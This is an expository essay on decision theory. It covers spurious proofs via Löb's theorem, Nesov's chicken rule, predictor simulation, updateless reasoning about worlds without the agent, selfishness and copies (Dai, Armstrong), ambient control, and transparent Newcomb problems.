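An agent that reasons by proof can also lose control of a very simple world with no predictor. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, receives whatever it takes, and can read all the source code, including its own. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that a valid proof could make such an agent take the $5. Benson-Tilsen (2014) works through an example in *UDT with Known Search Order*.

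His agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It stops at the first payoff it can prove for each action, whereas Slepnev's agent compares all the theorems it finds and takes the largest payoff. His agent also knows the order in which it searches. Suppose that for taking $10, it checks for a proof that the payoff is 0 before it checks for 10, and that for taking $5, it checks 5 first.

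The trouble comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if PA can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", PA can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "the agent takes $5". The agent can reason about it as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes $5.
2. PA then also proves that the agent doesn't take $10.
3. Because that premise is false, PA proves that if the agent takes $10, its payoff is 0.
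4. The agent checks for this proof first, so it finds it and stops looking for a better payoff from taking $10.
5. It also finds that taking $5 pays 5. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes $5.

The agent has shown that if PA proves the agent takes $5, then the agent does take $5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves unconditionally that the agent takes $5. The agent takes the $5, and every theorem it used is true. The theorem that taking $10 pays nothing is a spurious counterfactual. It is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and the agent doesn't take the $10 because it has proved this theorem.

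In the discussion under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Abram Demski compares this with a person who takes the $10 and has absurd ideas about what taking $5 would involve, such as having gone blind. Those ideas do no harm, because the person makes the right choice anyway. The agent's absurd ideas are instead about the option it ought to take, and they prevent it from ever finding out that they are absurd.

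A bad search order can arise by accident. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes adding a long, pointless computation to the part of the world program that pays $10. The proof that $10 is better must then include that computation, which makes it longer than the spurious proof. A designer could sensibly tell the agent to start with the actions likely to have short proofs, and so build an agent that takes $5. If the slow computation ended by paying $0 instead of $10, the same agent might make the right choice for a spurious reason.

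Dai's mathematical intuition can fail in the same way, even though it assigns probabilities. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent's intuition gives 99% probability to each of two plain if-then statements, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent then takes action 2, which makes both statements true, the first because its premise is false. An intuition that gives high probability only to true statements can therefore still lead the agent to the worse action, so training it to avoid false statements wouldn't be enough.

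### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a rule to block these proofs. Before the agent considers any payoffs, it searches for a proof, for each action, that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately. This rule is known as playing chicken with the universe. If PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action and make a theorem of PA false.

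The rule breaks the argument for taking $5 at step 4. If PA proved that the agent takes $5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take $10, and the rule would make the agent take the $10. Supposing that PA proves the agent takes $5 therefore no longer leads to the agent taking $5, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent then finds the ordinary proofs and takes the $10.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, in his model, an agent that knows only which actions and payoffs are possible can guarantee the best action only if it starts its search by looking, for every action, for a proof that the action yields at least the highest possible payoff. If the agent could prove it wouldn't take some action, it would then find such a proof for that action and take it, which amounts to Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen still dislikes the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also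 can't say whether an agent free to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also harder to apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities, where the nearest equivalent may only raise an action's probability from zero to something infinitely small.

In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's post, a reader suggested leaving the agent slightly uncertain about its own action, so that it never relies on a proof of what it will do. Garrabrant replied with a counterexample in which the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if their choices differ. The agent disregards proofs about itself, but it can still prove that its twin takes $5, so it takes $5 too. Garrabrant thought Nesov's rule seemed the place to start, but said it also had a weakness. An agent with an erratic proof search might miss "I take $5" but find "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". This wouldn't trigger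 the rule, so the harmful loop could still occur.

There are also misleading theorems that the rule doesn't prevent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where an agent gets 5 for action 2. For action 1, it gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA isn't. Nearly all mathematicians think PA is consistent, so action 1 looks better. The agent takes it only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. But if PA proved that, PA could also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Nesov's rule wouldn't change this, because PA can't prove that the agent won't take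 action 1.

FDT doesn't use proof search, but it has the same underlying difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that its decision function returns something it doesn't, which is a mathematical falsehood, without explaining how to calculate probabilities under that supposition. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act. That could be true, so the agent wouldn't have to reason from a mathematical falsehood. The theory would still need a rule for what else varies with the kind of agent one is, since in the smoking lesion problem the kind of people who smoke are also more likely to have the lesion.

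### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can lose control of the prediction if it has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Suppose the predictor is reliable but has modest computing power. The agent simulates it, learns the prediction, and takes both boxes because their contents no longer seem to depend on its choice. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent in detail, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent misses the $1,000,000 that a less powerful agent might have won.

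*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version with two systems of axioms, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds.

In the successful case, the predictor searches all PA proofs for one that settles what the agent does, while the agent searches only ZFC proofs below a certain length. Because the agent's search is finite, its action can be proved in PA by writing out every step. ZFC proves this, and also proves that whatever PA proves about the agent's action is true. It can therefore prove that the predictor will foresee one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and no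 proof that anything else yields more, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

The agent does badly if the two systems are swapped, so that the predictor makes the limited search in ZFC and the agent searches all of PA. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove what the forecast is. If the forecast were one-boxing, PA would prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent would take both. If the forecast is two-boxing, the best payoff PA can prove for any action is $1,000, from taking both boxes, so the agent still takes both. ZFC can quickly prove that the agent takes both boxes either way, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

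The agent may not have made a mistake. A commenter on the post points out that PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that its predictor is reliable, and an agent that doubts its predictor may be right to take both boxes. But the commenter still worries that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing and doesn't also prove that it yields $1,000,000. Because the agent has only the first proof, it treats the prediction as settled, even though the predictor made it by reasoning about what the agent would do.

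*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a game in which a human can exploit an agent that can simulate them. The human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets paid the number they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. If the agent simulates the human to find out their number and then makes the best reply, the human can write 9, and the agent will write 1.

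*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes that the agent start with small limits on its Simulator and Correlator and raise them only when it needs to. If the predictor is a smaller version of the agent, with the same code and a tighter limit on computing time, the agent should be able to prove early that their outputs are equal, and take one box before it has the resources to simulate the predictor. This depends on the two sharing nearly all their code, and the post doesn't show that the idea works for predictors that are built differently. The agent's success also depends on not finding out the predictor's output too soon. Updateless agents in general face the question of which facts they should decide without.

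### Is this only correlation?

A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still object that "control" is the wrong word. The predictor studied the agent, and the agent's character led to both the forecast and the choice. On this view, the two are correlated because they share a cause, and the choice does not control the forecast. Slepnev himself put "control" in quotation marks when he described a program inside a larger one.

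Defenders of logical dependence reply that they don't treat every correlation this way, and that even a CDT agent recognises the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering such an agent a binding commitment to take one box, effective before the predictor makes its forecast, and another to give up smoking, effective before the cancer has spread. The agent eagerly accepts the first but rejects the second, because committing to give up smoking would do nothing about the lesion.

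Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that contains both kinds of link. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this.

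An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because given the message, paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But the agent's choice doesn't affect the scandal, which has a 0.4% chance of happening whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse. The policy does affect how often the message arrives, which is 99.6% of the time for an agent that would pay and 0.4% of the time for one that would refuse. The paying agent loses $100.2 million on average and the refusing agent loses $0.6 million. Someone who calls both links mere correlation cannot explain why the agent should ignore the link between paying and the scandal but take account of the link between its policy and the message.

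The sceptic can answer that these examples concern policies and commitments that exist before the forecast. CDT is consistent with the view that agents benefit from being the kind that predictors reward. But under CDT, the choice itself can't affect the forecast once it has been made. If a cosmic ray made the agent's hand reach for both boxes at the last moment, the million would still be there. This is true, so the forecast doesn't depend on the movement of the hand. According to FDT, it depends on the computation that normally moves the hand, which the predictor had to get right in order to forecast anything.

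The two theories therefore disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently. A CDT agent that considers taking both boxes holds the past fixed, and so allows for an impossible case in which it takes both and a perfect predictor has filled the opaque one. An FDT agent holds the link between the choice and the prediction fixed, and so imagines that the past was different. If it can't see into the box, it has no evidence against that imagined past. In counterfactual mugging it does, because it has seen the coin land tails, and logical dependence alone doesn't tell it to keep counting the world where the coin landed heads.

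## How can a decision matter in a world that does not contain the agent?

In counterfactual mugging, the agent exists whichever way the coin lands. It pays $100 in one world and receives $10,000 in the other. But Dai's procedure doesn't require the agent to exist in the world where Omega gives out the $10,000. Omega could give the money to somebody else in a world where the agent never existed, and an updateless agent that cared about that person could still have reason to pay the $100.

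### The condition for paying

The following illustration doesn't come from the literature. In world A, a company builds an agent that wants only for hospitals to have more money, whichever world they are in. The agent has $100 and will give it to a hospital unless something better comes up. In world B, the company goes bankrupt before it can build the agent, but the blueprints survive. A rich collector studies them to work out whether the agent would have paid Omega $100 if asked in A. If she concludes that it would have, she gives $10,000 to a hospital in B. In A, Omega explains all this to the agent and asks for its $100.

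The decision depends on six quantities:

- *p* and *q* are the prior probabilities of A and B.
- *c* is what paying costs in A, and *G* is the benefit the collector can produce in B.
- *a* is the chance that the collector forecasts "pays" if the agent's policy is to pay, and *b* is the chance that she forecasts "pays" if its policy is to refuse.

The policy of paying is worth *qaG* − *pc*, and the policy of refusing is worth *qbG*. Paying is therefore better if

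*q*(*a* − *b*)*G* > *pc*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01. The agent can ignore the remaining 0.49 of probability, because its decision makes no difference in those worlds. Paying has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50 and an expected benefit of 0.01 × $10,000 × (*a* − *b*) = $100 × (*a* − *b*), so the agent pays only if *a* − *b* is greater than 0.5. If the collector forecasts "pays" for 90% of agents that would pay and 10% of those that would refuse, the expected benefit is $80, which is $30 more than the cost. If her figures are 70% and 40%, the expected benefit is only $30 and the agent should refuse.

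An updating agent refuses no matter how good the collector is. It knows without seeing a coin that it isn't in B, because it exists and nobody in B built it.

### Weight, influence and stakes

The condition depends on B's prior, the benefit at stake in B, and the difference *a* − *b*, which measures how much the agent's policy influences the forecast. It does not depend on whether the agent exists in B. Even a slight influence is enough for B to count, but if the policy has no influence, *a* − *b* is zero and B drops out of the condition, however much the agent cares about what happens there.

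In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if its influence on the forecast is greater than 0.01. World B has a fiftieth of World A's weight, so the threshold is fifty times as high. With *p* at 0.5 and a cost of $100, the threshold varies as follows.

| Prior of B | Benefit in B | Influence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10,000 | More than 0.01 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | More than 0.5 |
| 0.01 | $1,000,000 | More than 0.005 |
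| 0.001 | $10,000 | More than 5, which is impossible |

A world without the agent will often carry little weight in its decision, because the agent can rarely influence what happens there. Nobody in B can question the agent or observe its past behavior. The collector has the agent's blueprints, but someone who had only heard that people once planned to build such an agent would have to guess its behavior from broad traits, and the agent's decision has no influence on that guess.

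The agent has a similar problem, because it must estimate its influence on a world it can't inspect. Some worlds may depend on its choice in ways too convoluted for it to discover. If it has no idea which option would help in such a world, it expects the same result there from every option, and the world doesn't affect its decision.

Other worlds may also give the agent a reason to refuse. Suppose a world C has a prior of 0.004, and a collector there is as reliable as the better one in B but gives her $10,000 if she concludes that the agent would *refuse*. With an influence of 0.8, B adds $80 to the expected value of paying and C subtracts $32. The remaining $48 is less than the expected cost of $50, so the agent refuses.

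High stakes can make up for weak influence. If the collector in B has $1,000,000 to give, an influence of 0.01 is worth 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $100, and the agent should pay even though the collector barely does better than chance. But the decision then depends on a tiny influence that the agent can't measure. If the agent's influence is actually −0.01, because the collector slightly misreads the blueprints, paying costs the hospitals in B an expected $100 on top of the $50 it costs in A.

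### An argument from one's own existence

A common defence of paying in counterfactual mugging is that the agent would have committed to paying if it had known about the game before the toss. This defence is harder to use here, because the agent has never been able to wonder whether it was in B.

Benja Fallenstein raised this difficulty in 2010 with a variant of the mugging. Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so everyone has always been able to know that paying would bring them nothing. Nobody has ever had a reason to become someone who pays, and Fallenstein concluded at the time that one shouldn't.

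Fallenstein later changed position, using the idea of an l-zombie, short for "logical philosophical zombie". An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. Some computation would produce all the person's thoughts, but nobody ever runs it, so the person has no experiences. If the sky had turned green, everyone who remembers a blue sky would be an l-zombie. Omega might still be able to predict what they would do, as long as it could do so without simulating them.

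The l-zombie's reasoning is the same computation as the living person's, so the two can't reach different conclusions. If the living person thinks "I am conscious, so I exist, so the sky was always going to be blue, so I should refuse", then the l-zombie's computation also ends in a refusal, and Omega predicts a refusal in the green world. Fallenstein therefore came to think that one should pay.

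People can accept this without doubting their own existence. Fallenstein argues that if everyone concludes "I exist", everyone who actually has that thought is right. The l-zombies' computations also reach this conclusion, falsely. That usually does no harm, because nothing in the real world depends on it unless somebody acts on a prediction of what the l-zombies would do. An agent in A can therefore believe that it is in A and still take B into account when it chooses.

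Fallenstein also gives a much less comfortable example. Long ago, Omega tossed a coin that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it did. Omega now lets someone choose between a friendly AI that would secure humanity's future and the destruction of humanity. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple. It would then have saved humanity if it predicted that this person would choose destruction on heads, and destroyed humanity if it predicted that they would choose the AI. Under the prior, humanity survives with probability 0.999 if the person's policy is to choose destruction, and 0.001 if it is to choose the AI.

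Fallenstein thinks that destruction is most likely the correct choice, and that the person should be deeply sad about making it. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject updateless reasoning. Changing the arithmetic won't help them much, since tails was 999 times as likely. They can deny that the earlier probabilities should guide the choice once the person has seen that Alpha Centauri isn't purple. They can also say that the person has no reason to care about a world with a purple star.

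### Updating as not caring

Fallenstein developed the idea of not caring into a general interpretation of updating. On the usual interpretation, an agent that observes that it exists concludes that B is impossible. On Fallenstein's, the agent keeps its prior but doesn't care what happens in any world where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer with its present observations, so it assigns each of those worlds a utility of zero.

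Both interpretations advise refusing to pay in the hospital case. If A is the only world that contains the agent, updating raises A's probability to one, so paying is worth −$100. The indifferent agent leaves A's probability at 0.5, so paying is worth −$50. Refusing is worth $0 under both interpretations. Updating only rescales the values here, because the agent's policy doesn't affect whether it exists.

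On this interpretation, whether to pay is a question about values. An agent that is indifferent to B should refuse even according to UDT, because UDT ranks policies by whatever utility function the agent has. Fallenstein doubts that anyone has such preferences, though. Such an agent wouldn't care about a version of itself that had been identical until five seconds ago and had then seen something different.

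There is also a technical objection. Adding the same amount to every utility normally changes nothing, because it raises the value of every option equally. But if the worlds without the agent stay at zero, adding 100 to all the others makes existing more attractive relative to not existing. Fallenstein finds no such comparison in the ordinary idea of learning from evidence. This comparison would affect the agent's choices if a forecast decided whether the agent existed.

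McAllister distinguishes three views that an updateless agent that pays could hold about B. It could believe that all possible worlds are equally real and that it acts in all of them. It could believe that only A is actual and still care what happens in merely possible worlds. Or it could care only about doing the right act in the actual world, where "right" means whatever its fixed formula ranks highest. All three agents pay in the same cases, so UDT doesn't require the agent to think that B is real.

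In March 2014, Dai responded to Fallenstein by proposing that an agent might care less about worlds in which it doesn't exist, without ignoring them. Dai illustrated this with a counterfactual mugging that offers $101 instead of $10,000 and still costs $100. A fully updateless agent pays, because its expected gain is ½ × $101 − ½ × $100 = $0.50. An agent that gives the world with the $101 prize only 99% of its normal weight compares $99.99 with $100 and refuses.

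If the agent in the hospital case multiplies B's weight by *w*, it pays if *wq*(*a* − *b*)*G* > *pc*. With an influence of 0.8, it pays if *w* is greater than 0.625. In the original mugging, with a perfect predictor and $10,000 at stake, it pays if *w* is greater than 0.01. A moderate discount therefore changes the decision only when the costs and benefits are fairly close.

Dai also suggested that an agent's utility function might have two parts. The part concerned with other people would be updateless, and the part concerned with the agent itself would change as it made observations. Such an agent would refuse to pay $100 to give itself $101 in another world, but it could still pay for the sake of hospitals in B.

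### What a selfish agent has at stake

Suppose the collector offers to put the $10,000 in the agent's own bank account instead. In B the agent has no account and will never spend anything, so if it cares only about its own wealth, *G* is zero and it should refuse. An agent can have a reason to act for B only if it values something else there, such as other people's welfare or the success of a cause.

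This matters because people seem to be at least partly selfish, and selfishness is hard to fit into an updateless theory. It also led Dai to consider a discount. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to design a selfish agent. One agent cares only about its own perceptions, like AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Another has a detailed description of itself built in and cares about whoever fits it. The third starts out caring about everyone, but whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

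Dai asks how these designs would respond to the counterfactual mugger. The same reasoning extends to a world without the agent.

| What the agent cares about | Counterfactual mugging | World without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | Refuses | Refuses |
| Whoever fits a fixed description of it | Pays | Refuses |
| Whoever has shared all its observations | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hospitals in every world | Pays | Pays if its influence is large enough |

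The agent with a fixed description pays the mugger because the person who collects the $10,000 also fits that description. It has nothing to gain in B, where nobody fits it.

Dai points out that the two designs that refuse the mugger would want to change themselves if they could. In the comments, he gives a simpler example of the same instability. A selfish agent is about to be copied, after which one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other copy. But if the chooser cares only about its own perceptions, it will take the one unit for itself. The agent therefore has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

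The stable design doesn't seem to fit humans, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter replied that a brain could value whoever it is attached to. Similarly, a file position stored in a computer's memory leads to the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. This may explain how a person can be selfish without a built-in description, but it still gives that person nothing to value in B, where the brain isn't attached to anyone.

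According to Dai, an AI that noticed its values were changing with each observation would freeze them. A human might instead decide the changes had been a mistake and try to reverse them. But someone who reversed all of them would go back to caring about everyone and no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't say which response is right, and he allows that people might keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value it.

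A more recent comment, under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, connects selfishness to updating. The commenter argues that agents able to rewrite themselves would soon stop updating on their own existence, so only a tiny fraction of the moments in agents' lives would involve such updating. The commenter finds this strange if updating is correct, but suggests that updating may be correct for people with indexical values (values that refer to "me" or "now"), and that humans have such values. If so, a human could be right to refuse to pay for B while an agent with impartial values is right to pay.

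### Copies and influence

World B contains no copies of the agent, but other worlds might contain several. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) explains how an agent can take its copies into account without assigning a probability to being any particular one. Its main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, someone puts Sleeping Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3.

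Armstrong turns the question into a decision. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose that she cares only about funding some cause, and that she decides the same way every time because she can't tell one waking from another. At a price of *x*, she makes one losing purchase on heads and two winning purchases on tails. Before the experiment, the policy of buying is worth

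½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should buy if the price is below £2/3.

Someone who thought tails had a probability of 2/3 would pay up to the same price. But Armstrong keeps the probability at 1/2, as would an outsider who didn't exist in either world. Tails counts for more because her decision determines two purchases in that world. If she cared about the average result per waking instead of the total, the policy would be worth ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and she would pay only up to £1/2.

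The calculation extends to a world without Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that on heads she never exists, but a trustee forecasts whether she would have bought the coupon and, if the forecast is yes, spends *x* of the cause's money on one. If her influence on the forecast is *d*, she should buy if *x* is below 2/(2 + *d*). With a perfect forecast the limit is £2/3, the same as when she woke once on heads. If the forecast doesn't depend on her, the limit rises to £1, because her decision to buy loses nothing on heads. How much each world counts in her decision depends on how much her policy affects what happens there, so a world with no copy of her can count as much as a world with one.

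Armstrong's treatment of selfishness makes Dai's problem more concrete. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, one person is created, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. If it lands tails, both are created. They are identical apart from their names. Armstrong distinguishes a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty, who cares only about herself, from a psychologically selfish one, who also cares about Snow White in the world where Snow White exists alone.

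| World and prior | Value of buying, physically selfish | Value of buying, psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

Weighting these values by the priors gives ½ − ¾*x* for the physically selfish Sleeping Beauty, who should pay up to £2/3, and ½ − *x* for the psychologically selfish one, who should pay up to £1/2. The difference comes from the world that contains Snow White but not Sleeping Beauty, because how much that world matters depends on what counts as oneself. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to do so.

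His full theory, anthropic decision theory, also covers agents who aren't identical. It relies on what he calls a self-confirming linking, a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that holds if both believe it. If two identical copies believe they will decide the same way, they will. If they believe they will decide in opposite ways, they will reason identically from that belief and still make the same decision, so that linking is not self-confirming. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the outsider's probabilities.

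Suppose each copy of Sleeping Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, and the coupon is worth 5 pence more to her if she does. The copies can no longer assume that they will agree at every price, but they can still assume it for prices below £2/3 and for prices more than 5 pence above that. This is enough for them to buy when the price is low. Causal decision theorists can object that neither copy affects the other, and Armstrong acknowledges that they may reject this part of his argument.

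World B contains no second agent to share such a link. The collector's forecast depends on the agent's choice, but the agent's choice doesn't have to depend on a forecast of the collector's choice. An exchange between agents in different worlds would require dependence in both directions.

### Worlds that never mention the agent

The collector in B at least has the agent's blueprints, but Nesov claims that an agent can control things that don't contain it in any form, and that these don't have to be worlds in which time passes. This follows from his idea of ambient control. He describes the agent as being at first "nowhere and everywhere", and says it must work out what depends on it.

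His example is a program that runs every possible program on every possible input and records every step. It takes no input, and a short piece of code would specify it completely. Yet what a mathematician has for breakfast controls part of its output, because one of the programs it runs describes the mathematician's decision. Nobody needs to know this to run the program, and finding which part of the record depends on the mathematician would take a lot of work.

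Nesov also suggests that this program could connect worlds that have no causal contact. The program is so simple that agents in many different worlds could analyse it and base decisions on what they found. Their conclusions would then depend partly on anyone whose decisions helped determine the program's output. An agent with limited reasoning ability usually couldn't rule out that someone's conclusion depended on its own decisions, so it would have to consider the possibility.

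The example shows that a world can depend on an agent without mentioning it, but doesn't show that the dependence is strong. The record also covers countless agents who closely resemble the mathematician but eat something else for breakfast, and someone studying it has no obvious reason to respond to one of them in particular. In the condition for paying, *a* − *b* may be positive but far too small to justify any cost.

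One critic objected that this isn't what people mean by control. He would say he controlled a lamp that came on whenever he had an even number of eyes open, but he wouldn't say he controls the abstract fact of whether that number is even, though it also depends on him. Nesov replied that a decision theory needs the idea of control only to identify the consequences an agent should evaluate by its preferences, so if an agent can value abstract things, the theory has to cover its control over them too.

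The critic still worried that how much such an agent cared might depend on how the case was described. Controlling something as real as the laptop on one's desk may sound important, but the same case may sound unimportant when described as one more abstraction that happens to be a function of one's behaviour. Human goals also evolved in a single, clear reality, so there may be no unique way to extend them to every mathematical possibility. These are reasons to doubt that people have settled preferences about most of the things they could control in Nesov's sense, though they are not objections to the mathematics of control.

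### Does the agent act there, or only a model of it?

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that the agent does nothing in B. The collector makes the donation, and at most she has a model of the agent in her head. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* led to an exchange about this kind of objection, and Nate Soares published the exchange as *Notes on "Can you control the past"*.

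Soares grants much of what the sceptic says, and doesn't think that he, as a whole person, can control the past. He claims only that his decision algorithm, a much smaller part of him that may run in many more places, controls what comes after each of its instances. A predictor that reasons accurately about the algorithm's result instantiates it "in the relevant sense", even if the predictor simulates nothing else about him.

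Soares thinks it odd to credit the whole person with a prediction that depended only on the algorithm. He compares this to two calculations. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 1,331 is divisible by 7, and bets on the result. Later, someone else uses a different calculator to find out whether 1,331 is prime, a calculation that includes the same check. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation was responsible for the bet.

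Carlsmith replied that the idea would probably still feel "kind of magical" to him, because he identifies with his full self. If a squid-like creature ten light years away ran his decision algorithm, he would feel as though he controlled something else far away. Soares responded with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Two players on opposite sides of a room may both work out that they should hunt the stag. Neither controls the other, but the same calculation determines what they both do. This wouldn't work if they had to draw matching pictures to amuse a child, because each drawing would depend on personal details the other didn't share. Carlsmith found the example useful, but thought that any further disagreement would soon become a debate about the best way to talk.

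The agent in A can decide whether to pay without settling that debate. The values of *a* and *b* are the same whether the collector's model counts as the agent, part of it, or something else. The decision depends instead on whether she has captured the reasoning behind the choice. A choice between paying and refusing is easier to capture than a drawing. An agent that based its choice on passing moods or obscure personal details would be harder to forecast and would lose influence in B.

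The sceptic's stronger objection concerns what the modelled agent believes. To make her forecast, the collector has to consider an agent that finds itself in A and hears Omega's offer, although nobody in B ever hears it. Demski's *Coherent Care* discusses two standards for when a decision problem may include such cases. The more permissive one allows a predictor to imagine an agent observing something that never happens. The stricter one requires the imagined agent to know that it may be imaginary and to assign accurate probabilities to this.

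Under the stricter standard, an agent that updates could pay for the right reasons. Suppose the collector's forecast is perfect and the agent thinks it may itself be the collector's model. If it divides its confidence between A and B in proportion to their priors, it gives A a probability of 50/51 and B a probability of 1/51. Paying then has an expected cost of about $98 and an expected benefit of about $196. An updateless agent compares an expected cost of $50 with an expected benefit of $100. The ratio is the same, so both agents pay.

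Demski prefers the permissive standard because he thinks it is more general, although he could imagine deciding that both standards cover the same problems. The stricter standard also has to specify how probable an agent should consider it that it is each of its copies, a question Armstrong avoids. And it makes idle imaginings matter. If people in B imagined the agent thousands of times without acting on what they imagined, an updating agent would have to take seriously the possibility of being one of those imaginary agents. An updateless agent could ignore them.

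If the collector instead made her forecast by proving something about the blueprints, the agent couldn't suspect that it was her model. An agent that updates would then have no reason to pay, but an updateless agent would still pay if her conclusion depended enough on what it would choose.

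## Can a predicted choice decide what the agent sees, or whether it exists?

In the hospital case, a forecast of the agent's choice affected strangers in another world. A forecast can also affect the agent's own situation, including what it sees when it chooses. The simplest example is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

### A full box in plain view

One box holds $1,000, as before. Omega put $1,000,000 in the other box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Otherwise, Omega left it empty. The agent looks, sees the million, and has to decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

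A CDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what they hold. In the original problem, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because its choice is evidence about what that box contains. Here it already sees that the box is full, so learning that it will take both would only convince it that Omega has made a mistake. It therefore expects $1,000 more from taking both, and does so. Omega can predict this of either agent, so neither is likely to see a full box.

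An updateless agent compares policies, which now have to cover two observations. If Omega's forecasts are perfect, the four policies have these results.

| If the large box is empty | If it is full | What the agent sees | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

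The agent picks one of the first two policies, so it leaves behind $1,000 that it can see. These policies differ only in what the agent would do if the large box were empty, which it never sees. A comment under *Coherent Care* recommends taking only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, and this is the better policy if Omega sometimes errs. If Omega's forecasts are right 99% of the time, the expected payoff of this policy is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, compared with $990,000 for always taking one box and $11,000 for always taking both.

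In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends taking both boxes. The agent can see that the million is there, and taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. It seems irrelevant to him what the box would have held if the agent's theory had recommended something else. Discussing a similar case of blackmail, he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

The rules have to specify which situation Omega's prediction is about. Omega couldn't follow a rule to fill the large box exactly when the agent ends up taking only that box, because some agents would take both boxes on seeing it full and only the large one on seeing it empty. Whatever Omega did with such an agent would break the rule. Suppose instead that Omega leaves the large box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only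 the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. An agent with this policy would leave with nothing if the large box were empty, but Omega always fills it for such an agent.

The agent can also learn about other events from a full box, because a good prediction accounts for everything that would influence the choice. Suppose the agent has until evening to decide, and resolves to take one box if the stock market closes higher and both if it doesn't. If the agent sees a full box, and trusts both Omega and its own resolve, it can infer that the market will close higher, and so buy shares at once.

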